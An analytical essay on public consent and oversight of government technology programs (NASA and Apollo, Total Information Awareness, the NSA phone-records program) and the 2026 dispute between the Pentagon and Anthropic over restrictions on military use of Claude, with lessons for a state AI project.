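President Eisenhower at first wanted to keep all space work in the Defense Department. Day's *Invitation to Struggle* describes a White House meeting in February 1958 at which Eisenhower argued that military programs mattered most and that a second agency would duplicate them. Vice President Nixon replied that a separate civilian program would do more for the country's position in the world. James Killian, the president's science adviser, doubted that civilian scientists would have much say under the military. Eisenhower changed his mind within a month. Day thinks public opinion, which generally favored a civilian program, may also have swayed him, but cites only a trade magazine for this.

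Foreign opinion mattered a great deal. According to *Response to Sputnik*, officials expected other countries to see a secret military program as sinister, so they wanted an unclassified and visibly peaceful one. They also hoped, though they could not say so publicly, to fly spy satellites over the Soviet Union, and a peaceful program would help establish the right to fly satellites over any country. Kraemer, in *Organizing for Exploration*, thinks this policy made a civilian agency almost certain.

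The U.S. Congress' *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1958) put a civilian agency in charge of space activities, except those "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons, military operations or national defense. The Defense Department ran those, and the president decided unclear cases. Day calls the line "purposely blurry". The Space Act left more to the military than the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put even weapons work under a civilian commission that had to consult officers but did not answer to them. Under the 1958 test, a frontier AI model used mostly by civilians would arguably belong to the civilian agency, although a president could rule otherwise.

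At home, the division let scientists work openly and gave the Army, Navy and Air Force less reason to compete for the same projects. But NASA still used Air Force missiles as launchers and employed career officers as managers, including Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who directed Apollo. Eisenhower also assigned the CIA a photographic spy satellite program, later called CORONA. The government did not declassify it until 1995, so Americans knew very little about it when they debated NASA's work.

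### What people thought the Moon was worth

*Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) collects the polls and shows that NASA mostly lacked popular support in the 1960s. Roger Launius, a historian of spaceflight, had often heard people at NASA say that all would be well if the agency had the support it enjoyed in that decade. When pollsters asked whether people favored or opposed "US government spending to send astronauts to the Moon", a majority nearly always opposed it. Support for continuing lunar exploration passed half only in October 1965. The share who thought Apollo was worth its cost passed half only around the landing in July 1969, when it reached 53%.

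| Date | What pollsters asked about | Favorable | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Landing a man on the Moon (Gallup) | 33% | 58% |
| July 1967 | Landing a man on the Moon (Harris) | 43% | 46% |
| July 1967 | Whether the space program was worth $4 billion a year (Harris) | 34% | 54% |
| July 1969 | Whether Apollo was worth its cost | 53% | Not given |
| 1970 | Whether the landing justified its cost (Harris) | 39% | Not given |
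| 1989 | Whether the landing was worth its cost | 77% | Not given |
| May 2019 | Whether the space program's benefits justify its cost (AP-NORC) | 60% | 38% |
| 2026 | Whether the benefits of sending people into space are worth the costs (Ipsos) | 62% | 34% |

The 1961 result comes from Pessimists Archive's *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing*, and the 1967 results come from the Monmouth University Polling Institute's *Space Travel in the 21st Century*. Edwards-Levy's *Would you go to the moon?* reports the 1970 and 2026 figures. The 1989 figure comes from Scientific American, and the 2019 figure from AP-NORC's *Space Exploration* (2019). The later questions often cover the whole space program, so they do not measure quite the same opinion as the earlier ones.

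Mentioning the price lowers support. In a 1967 Harris poll, 43% favored the landing but only 34% thought the program worth $4 billion a year. In a 2003 poll that Edwards-Levy describes, support for a new program to send astronauts to the Moon was 22 points lower when the question included the phrase "spending billions of dollars". A poll that leaves out the cost of a state AI project will probably overstate support for it.

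People could also think Apollo a poor use of money without wanting to cancel it. In the summer of 1965, a third of Americans wanted to cut the space budget, 16% wanted to raise it, and the remaining half or so wanted neither or had no opinion. Over the next three and a half years, the share wanting cuts grew to 40%. Launius describes the public's attitude as general acquiescence.

Americans view Apollo much more favorably now than they did at the time. In a 1999 Pew survey, the space program topped their list of the country's greatest achievements of the century. Opinion of the atomic bombings has become less favorable. A government planning an AI project can't tell from current polls how people will judge the project a generation later.

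### How Apollo went ahead without a steady majority

President Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing to Congress in May 1961, a few weeks after a Soviet cosmonaut became the first person in space. In a taped White House meeting in November 1962, he told NASA's administrator, James Webb, that he was "not that interested in space" and that only beating the Soviet Union to the Moon could justify the expense. Launius concludes that the United States went to the Moon because it served political purposes during the Cold War, not because the public clamored for it.

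NASA had to ask Congress openly for money every year, and Congress could refuse. NASA's budget grew from just under $1 billion in fiscal 1961 to $5.25 billion in fiscal 1965, according to Kraemer. For fiscal 1968, Congress gave NASA $511 million less than it requested, but only $50 million of the cut came from Apollo.

Spending in congressional districts made the yearly votes easier to win. Between 80% and 90% of NASA's money went to companies, universities and other outside suppliers, and the number of people working on its contracts rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. Kraemer notes that this spending gave many members of Congress a material interest in the program. The spending probably also gave them a reason not to examine the program closely.

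NASA launched its astronauts on live television, so it could not have hidden a disaster on the launch pad. The Soviet Union usually announced its flights only once they were under way.

Much of the opposition was about what else the money could buy. In a 1965 Harris poll that HuffPost cites, 57% thought it would be better spent on removing salt from seawater. *Newsweek* wrote in 1966 that the Vietnam War and urban poverty made spaceflight look like "an embarrassing national self-indulgence". The day before Apollo 11 launched, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led poor families and a mule cart to the Kennedy Space Center in protest. Thomas Paine, who had succeeded Webb as head of NASA, came out to meet them and said that NASA would not launch if staying on the ground would solve the country's poverty.

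These protesters lost the argument over spending, but they and other voters had been told Apollo's goal, deadline and rough cost. Congress could also have stopped the program in any year. Apollo therefore had a good claim to public consent through elected representatives, even though most people told pollsters it was not worth the money.

### The Apollo 1 fire

On January 27, 1967, the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch in a sealed Apollo capsule when it caught fire. The cabin was full of pure oxygen, in which materials burn fiercely, and the hatch took at least 90 seconds to open. All three died. According to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), nobody had classified the test as hazardous, although NASA had commissioned research on oxygen fires. The committee blamed overconfidence after years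 of safe tests with pure oxygen.

Webb appointed a review board the same day. He wanted people who already knew the Apollo system, and six of the eight members worked for NASA. The other two came from the Air Force and the Bureau of Mines. The one original member from outside the government, a Cornell University scientist, soon left, according to *Moonport*. NASA also asked congressional leaders to put off a full investigation until the board had finished, according to *Chariots for Apollo*. The director of the Kennedy Space Center forbade employees and contractors to discuss the technical side of the accident with anyone else.

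Reporters accused NASA of investigating itself and said the full story would never come out. Senator Charles Percy and Representative Donald Rumsfeld questioned the lack of outside investigators. But the board's report ran to almost 3,000 pages and severely criticized the capsule's design and workmanship and the absence of rescue teams at the test. The Senate committee took these criticisms as evidence that the board had been objective.

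That seems fair about the technical causes. Management was a more awkward subject for NASA, and members of Congress complained that the board had not analyzed whether weak management had allowed the danger to develop.

Congress learned more about the program's management from a leak. In December 1965 General Phillips had sent a harsh critique to North American Aviation, the company building the capsule, and NASA had not told Congress. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, Senator Walter Mondale asked about the document in February 1967 after a reporter's tip, and NASA at first denied that it existed. Mondale wrote that Congress first obtained it from an unofficial source. NASA testified that the problems Phillips found had not caused the fire. The Senate committee did not dispute this but said NASA should have informed it. Percy and Senator Edward Brooke worried that, without the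 fire, serious faults in the program might never have become known.

Thomas Baron, an inspector for North American at the launch site, had tried to expose some of them by giving reporters a long list of safety and quality problems. The company dismissed him three weeks before the fire. Some of its officials later told Congress that about half of his charges were well founded.

The inquiries led NASA to sharply restrict flammable materials in the cabin, order a hatch that opened quickly and create a safety office independent of the managers responsible for flights. Congress required an outside panel to advise NASA on hazards. NASA and North American replaced senior managers. The first crewed flight took place about 20 months late, in October 1968, and the expected cost of Apollo rose by $472 million, or about 2%. The Senate committee told NASA to put safety ahead of its target date, but the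 agency still met that date.

Congress oversaw NASA much better after the Apollo 1 fire than before it. Representative John Wydler admitted that his committee had been too easy on the agency for years. After three astronauts died so publicly, Congress had to ask harder questions, and the leaked critique gave it specific problems to ask about. In a classified AI project, anyone who leaked such a document could go to prison.

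### Whether AI needs an Apollo

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Matt Chessen and Craig Martell replied in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Lawfare, 2025) that Apollo was a better model. Chessen is a former diplomat who works at RAND, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer.

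They argue that people adopt technology only if they trust it, and that secret, centralized military development would be the surest way to make the public suspicious. They also point out that the Manhattan Project had a single intended use, while AI will be useful in many fields, so a country benefits most by applying it widely. Their proposed program would pay for AI education, civilian uses such as health care, safety research and new energy supplies. It would also present AI as a peaceful scientific effort, to avoid a militarized race with China.

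The argument about wide use is convincing, but Apollo is an odd example. Apollo had a single goal too, and Kennedy funded it to win a race. Most of the public also thought it cost too much, so its openness did not produce the broad support that Chessen and Martell want for AI. Their plan to help small businesses adopt AI looks more like the farm advice services they also mention. Their argument about secrecy is stronger. They trace public distrust of nuclear power to its association with weapons and to fear of radiation, and the Atomic Energy Commission's false reassurances about fallout can only have deepened that distrust.

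Openness was also less risky for a rocket than it would be for an AI model. A foreign engineer who watched a launch on television still needed factories, test stands and thousands of skilled workers to build a similar rocket. A frontier model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine its behavior, fit in computer files. Anyone who copies them can run the model on rented machines and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Chessen and Martell accept that expensive models need protection from theft but do not explain how an open program would protect them.

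A government could keep the weights secret and still disclose the project's budget, goals, accidents and rules for approving a new model. Deciding whether to publish test results is harder. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the public needs to know, but a detailed report could show an attacker what to ask for. The project could publish the finding and show the details only to outside inspectors with security clearances.

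However, officials would be tempted to extend the secrecy beyond national security. NASA kept Phillips's critique from Congress to protect its relations with a contractor. Brooke and Percy therefore proposed fixed rules on what NASA had to report, including any contract above about $20 million that was heading for a 15% cost overrun and any exceptional review of a contractor. A law on a state AI project could require officials to tell Congress about every failed safety test or attempted theft, so that Congress would not learn of problems only after a leak or a death.

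Those rules would also have to cover secret work. An open civilian AI laboratory and a classified military program could use the same model, whereas NASA's rockets and the CIA's satellites were different machines. The laboratory might publish its safety tests while the military removed the safeguards those tests had covered.

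## Total Information Awareness and the NSA's telephone records: two programs that lost consent

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, two US defense agencies began searching huge collections of data for terrorists. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, publicly described its plan, Total Information Awareness, and Congress ended the funding in 2003. The NSA collected most Americans' telephone records in secret until a contractor exposed the program in 2013. Officials could cite some kind of legal approval for each. Both programs resemble AI more than a bomb or a rocket program does, because they consisted largely of software and data, which an agency can copy, rename and move.

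### What Total Information Awareness was meant to do

DARPA created its Information Awareness Office in January 2002 under John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser. In 1990 a jury had convicted him of misleading Congress in the Iran-Contra affair. An appeals court overturned the verdict, but he was still an awkward choice to lead a program that depended on public trust.

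Total Information Awareness was based on the idea that people who plan an attack have to travel, communicate and spend money, and that each of these leaves a record. A single record looks ordinary, but software might detect a suspicious combination. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* describes 16 research projects that could have become part of the system. Some would search financial, communications and travel records for patterns. Others would translate foreign-language material in bulk or help senior officials rehearse their response to an attack.

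Opponents worried about privacy and mistakes. If one American in a million had been a terrorist, there would have been about 290 terrorists in the country at the time. Software that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand would still have flagged about 290,000 innocent people.

DARPA's Total Information Awareness program was unclassified, and Poindexter described it in a speech in August 2002. Few people noticed until the *New York Times* reported on it that November and the columnist William Safire attacked it a few days later. The office's seal, an eye on top of a pyramid gazing at the globe, made the program look worse.

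A senior Pentagon official said that Total Information Awareness would cost $10 million in fiscal 2003, but that figure covered only the work of joining its parts together. The Congressional Research Service counted $137.5 million for everything managed by the DARPA office that ran the project, and DARPA's director considered all of it part of Total Information Awareness.

### How Congress restricted it and then ended it

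In January 2003 the Senate adopted an amendment by Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, that required the administration to explain the program to Congress within 90 days or lose funding for it. The amendment, which became law the next month, also required the administration to get specific authorization from Congress before using the system on Americans.

The Pentagon did not want to operate the finished system. In March, Paul McHale, an assistant secretary of defense, told Congress that civilians should run such an "intrusive but perhaps essential capability". He expected it to go to law enforcement agencies supervised by courts and Congress, though he thought it appropriate for a military agency to develop the technology. An AI project could separate development from operation in the same way, but the program ended despite McHale's assurance.

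DARPA delivered its explanation on May 20, 2003, in its *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program*. It renamed the program because the old name had made some people think that the government would keep dossiers on citizens. It promised to study safeguards such as automatic records of who had searched for what, and said its tests used only artificial data or intelligence that the government already held lawfully. But lawfully held intelligence can include information about Americans, and the Congressional Research Service had reported two months earlier that an Army test site in Virginia was using such information.

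The new name backfired. Civil liberties groups on the left and right called for continued oversight, and an official quoted in the ACLU's *Pentagon Releases Report on Cyber-Surveillance System's Privacy Threat* (2003) called both the program and the government's promotion of it "Orwellian".

In July, Wyden and another senator publicized a different project of Poindexter's office, an online market where traders could have bet on political events in the Middle East, possibly including assassinations. The Pentagon canceled it the next day, and Poindexter soon resigned. In September, Congress cut off funding for Total Information Awareness and closed the office.

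Polls are limited evidence of how the wider public saw the program. In July 2002, before most people had heard of it, a Pew survey found the public divided over letting the government monitor everyone's internet activity if officials said this would prevent attacks, with 45% in favor and 47% against. The fiercest opposition came from newspapers and campaign groups. But members of Congress from both parties knew what they were voting on and voted to stop the program, which is a clear case of a legislature refusing consent.

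### What continued under classified budgets

The law that ended the program still allowed spending on "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", as described in a classified annex. Agencies could use these tools only for military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. Because the annex was classified, the public could read in the law that part of the program had survived but could not find out which part.

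In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the program's most important parts had moved to a research unit at NSA headquarters. The prototype that tied the system together was now called "Basketball", and Genoa II, a set of tools for analysts, was now called "Topsail". At a Senate hearing that month, Wyden asked whether parts of the program had moved to intelligence agencies. The directors of national intelligence and the FBI said they did not know, and Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA, would answer only in closed session.

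No public evidence shows that the NSA used these tools on Americans, and Congress had voted for the exception. Still, people who had campaigned against the program could no longer check what became of it. Congress also let DARPA openly continue four of the office's less controversial projects, but not the research on protecting privacy. If Congress publicly refused to fund a military AI project, a classified annex could likewise keep the model in use, possibly without the safeguards officials had promised while seeking support.

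### The secret interpretation behind the telephone program

The NSA began collecting telephone records in bulk in late 2001 on the president's authority alone. The fullest public account of what followed is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The board is an independent federal agency with five members, no more than three of whom may belong to the same party.

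In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that the NSA was also intercepting international calls and emails without court approval. Telephone companies became nervous about the records they were handing over, and *USA Today* was investigating that part of the program. The government therefore sought a court order to compel the companies to cooperate.

The government chose Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001, which let the FBI obtain business records for terrorism investigations, as the legal basis for the telephone program. Congress renewed the section in March 2006, after a long public debate about how far it should reach, and required that the records be relevant to an investigation. Government lawyers were already planning to use the section for the telephone program, but nobody mentioned this in the debate.

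On an ordinary reading, Section 215 let the FBI get a suspect's records. In May 2006 the government argued that nearly everyone's records were relevant, because terrorists' calls were among the billions of others and the NSA could find them only if it held all the records. A judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret to rule on intelligence surveillance, approved the request in a ten-page order that did not explain why he accepted this argument. No judge of that court wrote an opinion justifying the program until August 2013, almost three months after it leaked.

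The records contained the time and length of each call and the numbers involved, but not names or what was said. An analyst could search them only by starting from a number that the NSA reasonably suspected was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then see that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 100 contacts, these three steps would have reached about a million numbers.

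### Oversight by a court and committees

The telephone records program had much more oversight than the Manhattan Project. The surveillance court reviewed it about every 90 days, and the intelligence and judiciary committees of both houses received the court's first order.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court heard only the government's side. Former judges told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that this was fine for a request to watch one person, but that hearing opposing views would have improved their decisions on whole programs. The court also had to rely on the NSA's description of its own systems, and in early 2009 it learned that the description was wrong. NSA software had been comparing incoming records every day with a list of nearly 18,000 telephone numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had met the court's standard of suspicion.

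Keith Alexander, the agency's director, told the court that no single person had had a complete technical understanding of the system. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the NSA's reading of his court's orders "strains credulity", and that he no longer trusted the government to do its utmost to comply. He made the agency get the court's permission before it searched for any number. But he let the collection continue, because officials had sworn it was vital to national security and he had no independent way to test that claim.

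Supporters of secret oversight can fairly cite this episode, since the government reported the violations itself and the court imposed stricter rules, all before the public knew of the program. But the violations had gone on for more than two years. A court supervising a secret AI project would have greater difficulty, because even the people who build a frontier model cannot fully explain its behavior.

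Congress voted twice to extend Section 215, in 2010 and 2011. Before each vote, the administration gave the intelligence committees a five-page paper on the program to share with other members. Members could read it in a secure room, without making copies or taking their notes away, and most had no aide with the clearance to help them. The paper did not explain how Section 215 could authorize the program. In 2011 the House committee did not share the paper, so representatives who had joined since the previous vote could not read it, although officials offered briefings.

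Wyden, who sat on the Senate intelligence committee, knew about the telephone records program but could not reveal it, so he could not start an open debate like the one he had used to stop Total Information Awareness. In 2011 he warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. In an open hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir", and then, "Not wittingly." He later apologized.

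The oversight board could not help for most of this time either. Congress had made it independent in 2007, but all its seats were empty from January 2008 until August 2012.

### The 2013 disclosures and the polls

On June 5, 2013, the *Guardian* published the first of a series of stories based on documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The first story described the telephone program, and later stories described another program that collected the emails and calls of foreigners abroad.

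*USA Today* had already reported on the NSA's collection of telephone records in May 2006. In a Gallup poll that month, 57% of Americans said they would feel their privacy had been violated if their own phone company had handed over their records. But the government did not confirm the program until the 2013 leak, and the bulk collection continued until 2015.

Most Americans did not turn against the NSA's telephone records program at once. The Pew Research Center's *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-terror Tactic* (2013) reported that 56% found it acceptable in the first days after the leak. Gallup found majority disapproval the same week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans oppose, Democrats support NSA surveillance, poll says* (2013). Only Pew's question mentioned court orders. Pew then asked the public the same question three times, with results reported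 in *Public Split over Impact of NSA Leak, But Most Want Snowden Prosecuted* (2013), *Few See Adequate Limits on NSA Surveillance Program* and *Obama's NSA Speech Has Little Impact on Skeptical Public* (2014).

| Date | What the question described | Favorable | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 6–9, 2013 (Pew) | The NSA getting "secret court orders" to track the calls of millions of Americans to investigate terrorism | 56% | 41% |
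| June 2013 (Gallup) | Federal efforts to "compile telephone call logs and Internet communications" | 37% | 53% |
| June 12–16, 2013 (Pew) | Government collection of telephone and internet data "as part of anti-terrorism efforts" | 48% | 47% |
| July 17–21, 2013 (Pew) | Same question | 50% | 44% |
| January 15–19, 2014 (Pew) | Same question | 40% | 53% |

The last three rows are the best evidence that public opinion changed, because the question's wording stayed the same. The public was evenly split or slightly favorable at first, and a majority disapproved seven months later. President Obama announced new limits on the program during the January survey, but half the public had heard nothing about them, and most of those who had heard thought the limits would make little difference to privacy.

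Party loyalty had some influence on these views, as it does on views of other federal agencies. In 2006, under President Bush, 28% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats said they would feel violated if the government had their records. In June 2013, under Obama, 68% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats said so.

People's judgment of the program depended heavily on whether they trusted its limits. In July 2013, 56% thought that the courts did not adequately limit what the government collected, and 70% thought that the government also used the data for purposes other than investigating terrorism. Those who thought the courts' limits were adequate approved of the program by 75% to 21%, while those who did not disapproved by 62% to 36%. The program did have limits, but the government had kept them secret along with the rest of the program, so people first heard of them from officials defending the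 program after it leaked.

In January 2014, 45% of Americans said the leak had served the public interest and 43% said it had harmed it, but 56% wanted the government to prosecute Snowden.

### What a change of wording did

Pew also ran a split-sample experiment with 2,002 adults in July 2013, published as *Government Surveillance* (2013). Interviewers asked whether people would favor or oppose the government collecting data from nearly all calls or emails in the country, and varied the rest of the description. Adding "with court approval" raised support by 12 points, and adding "as part of anti-terrorism efforts" raised it by 9. Support was 41% when the description included both phrases and limited collection to details such as dates and numbers, and 16% when it included neither phrase and had the government collecting the content of calls or emails.

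In Pew's experiment, opponents outnumbered supporters however the surveillance was described, even though half the public approved of the actual program in a separate Pew survey that month. Pew attributes the difference to presenting the surveillance as something the government might do in the experiment, but as something it was already doing in the other survey. Wording may also have contributed, because the experiment's questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2013) specified "nearly all" calls or emails and the other survey did not. But if Pew is right, a government could win more approval for an AI project by starting it before asking the public. Any poll about an existing project would then overstate how many people would have agreed to it beforehand.

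The words "with court approval" raised support and were accurate, but respondents were not told that the court met in secret, heard only one side and had at first given no reasons. A pollster who described an AI project as having "independent oversight" would probably find a similar increase, whatever that oversight involved.

### The findings against the program, and the agencies' defense

In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board voted three to two to recommend that the government end the NSA's telephone records program. The majority concluded that Section 215 of the Patriot Act did not authorize it. The records had no connection to a specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and treating them all as relevant put no limit on what could count as relevant. Section 215 also allowed only the FBI to obtain records, and it did not provide for orders requiring companies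 to supply new ones every day.

The majority also could not identify a single case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. But in June 2013, 53% of Americans had told Pew that the government's data collection had helped prevent attacks. Alexander had testified that month that the NSA's surveillance had helped stop dozens of them. As with the atomic bomb, people had to judge a secret program's results largely on the government's word.

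The agencies mainly argued that secrecy kept terrorists from learning how the NSA might trace them, and that elected representatives had known about the program. Obama said in June 2013 that every member of Congress had been briefed.

Rachel Brand, one of the board's two dissenters, compared the program to insurance because its value lay in having the records ready for the next large plot. Officials had testified that such records might have helped prevent the September 11 attacks. She also argued that an intelligence program can be legitimate even if the public doesn't know about it or its legal justification. Elisebeth Collins Cook, the other dissenter, pointed out that at least 15 federal judges had authorized the program. Both warned that officials who expect to be condemned years later may become too timid to prevent an attack.

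The defenders' strongest point is that the officials acted in good faith, which the majority accepted. The argument for secrecy is convincing for details such as which companies took part and which numbers analysts were searching. It is weaker for the meaning of a law, which the majority thought the government could explain without exposing any operation. Terrorists who knew that the NSA kept everyone's records might have avoided the telephone, but Congress accepted that risk when it later wrote the replacement program into a public statute. Some members of Congress learned of the program in briefings, but they had no real chance to question its legal basis, and voters could not hold any of them responsible.

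### The appeals court and the USA FREEDOM Act

In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 205 against restricting the NSA's telephone records program. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the program exceeded what Section 215 allowed, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center noted in *Watchdog Report Shows Wiretap Powers Ineffective* (2016). The government had argued that Congress approved its interpretation by extending the section twice. The judges replied that Congress could not have approved a program that many of its members, and the entire public, did not know about. They did not decide whether the program was constitutional, and they let it continue while Congress debated a new law.

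Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in June 2015, by 338 votes to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate. The act required the NSA to stop collecting telephone records in bulk. The telephone companies kept the records, and with an order from the surveillance court the agency could get those of a suspect and of people up to two steps away in the chain of calls. The act also let outside lawyers argue before the court in important cases and required the government to publish or summarize the court's major rulings.

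The telephone program could therefore win votes without secrecy. The NSA lost the broadest version because the program became public, but large majorities in both houses of Congress approved a narrower one. The NSA stopped using the new system in 2019, after technical problems had led it to receive records it had no right to hold.

Congress now has to decide whether to extend the Defense Production Act. If officials have privately concluded that the act's little-used allocation power lets them take control of an AI company's models, a vote to extend it would not mean that Congress consented to that interpretation. The vote might not count as legal approval either, under the appeals court's reasoning.

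## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions. The two sides were arguing about who decides what a military may do with frontier AI, though the government was not trying to own or run a laboratory. Pollsters asked the public about the dispute while it was going on.

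Anthropic was already a military supplier. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

### From a contract clause to a blacklist

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the account of how the dispute began given by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions. The military could not use Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons pick and attack targets without a person deciding, or for "mass surveillance of Americans".

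In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept that language. If Anthropic refused, it could lose its contract, be labeled a supply-chain risk, or face an order under the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would apply the supply-chain-risk label. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

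Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. According to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026), the label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. It also stops other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, so it harms Anthropic much more than a canceled contract would.

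Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. It won in California, where Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing the government, and had no articulable reason to think the company would sabotage its model. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that her ruling is still in effect.

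But on September 25 the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law, a 2018 statute on supply-chain security. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported regulating AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The two courts therefore applied different laws and disagreed about the government's motive. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

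On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). In late November, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed decisions favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

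A victory for Anthropic may come too late to change what the military uses. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, and had begun deploying frontier models tuned for military use (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### The Pentagon's case

Defense officials said in February that they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which they called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. They objected to needing a company's permission. A commander who relies on a model in combat has to know it will work. The appeals court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation then under way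 abroad. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block uses the department believed the contract allowed.

The Pentagon also had a democratic argument. Voters choose the president, and the Senate confirms the defense secretary, but nobody outside Anthropic chose Amodei. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Aschenbrenner made much the same point about the chain of command when he predicted a government project. One Republican voter told pollsters that Anthropic was like a fork maker that forbids customers to eat with their right hand.

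This argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the word "lawful". A promise to obey the law is weaker than the two prohibitions it would have replaced. The executive branch usually decides first what the law allows, and it may do so in secret. For nine years, government lawyers and a secret court treated the collection of nearly everyone's telephone records as lawful, until an appeals court ruled that it was not. The government can also buy location and browsing data about Americans from commercial brokers, often without a warrant. Its main rule on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, is a Pentagon directive that the department can rewrite itself.

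### Anthropic's case

In his public refusal, Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations and wanted only the two exceptions. He argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to control weapons without a person, and that AI could assemble scattered, legally purchased data into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. He also pointed out that the government's threats contradicted each other, because the government was treating Claude as both a security risk and essential to national security.

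Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, did not think the 2018 law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". A hidden flaw planted by a hostile state does seem different from a clause that the buyer can read before signing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority's reading gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even if nobody shows that they are hostile or acting in bad faith.

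Anthropic's position also has a problem with consent, because the company wrote its restrictions without asking the public and could drop them under a new owner or after a bad year. If companies may set the limits, a company with looser principles may set looser ones, and the military could face different rules depending on which model it bought.

If the Pentagon had only ended its contract with Anthropic, neither side would have had much to complain about, since a company can normally decline to sell something and a customer can normally buy elsewhere. The blacklist is harder to defend because it punishes a supplier for terms it had stated openly and discourages other suppliers from asking for the same. A vote in Congress on surveillance and autonomous weapons would have had a better claim to public consent than either Anthropic's contract or Hegseth's memorandum.

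### How many people were following it

Few people had followed the dispute closely when pollsters first asked about it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, paid for a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 adults, conducted online on February 25, the day before Amodei's refusal. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute and 12% had heard "a lot". More people must have heard of it once the president joined in, but the early answers are mostly reactions to the wording of the questions.

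Three other polls followed in March. YouGov asked adults about the dispute for *The Economist* early in the month. Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 adults from March 6 to 8 for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation. ARI published the results as its *National Tracking Poll* (2026). Change Research, a polling firm that works mostly for Democrats and progressive groups, surveyed 1,541 registered voters online from March 8 to 12 for its *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

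Three of the four polls made people choose between the company and the military.

| Poll | The choice | Company's side | Military's side | Democrats on company's side | Republicans on company's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, February | Companies may restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or must give the military full access | 53% | 29% | 58% | 43% |
| YouGov, March | Companies may restrict military use, or the military may use AI tools any way it wants | 44% | 25% | 64% | 24% |
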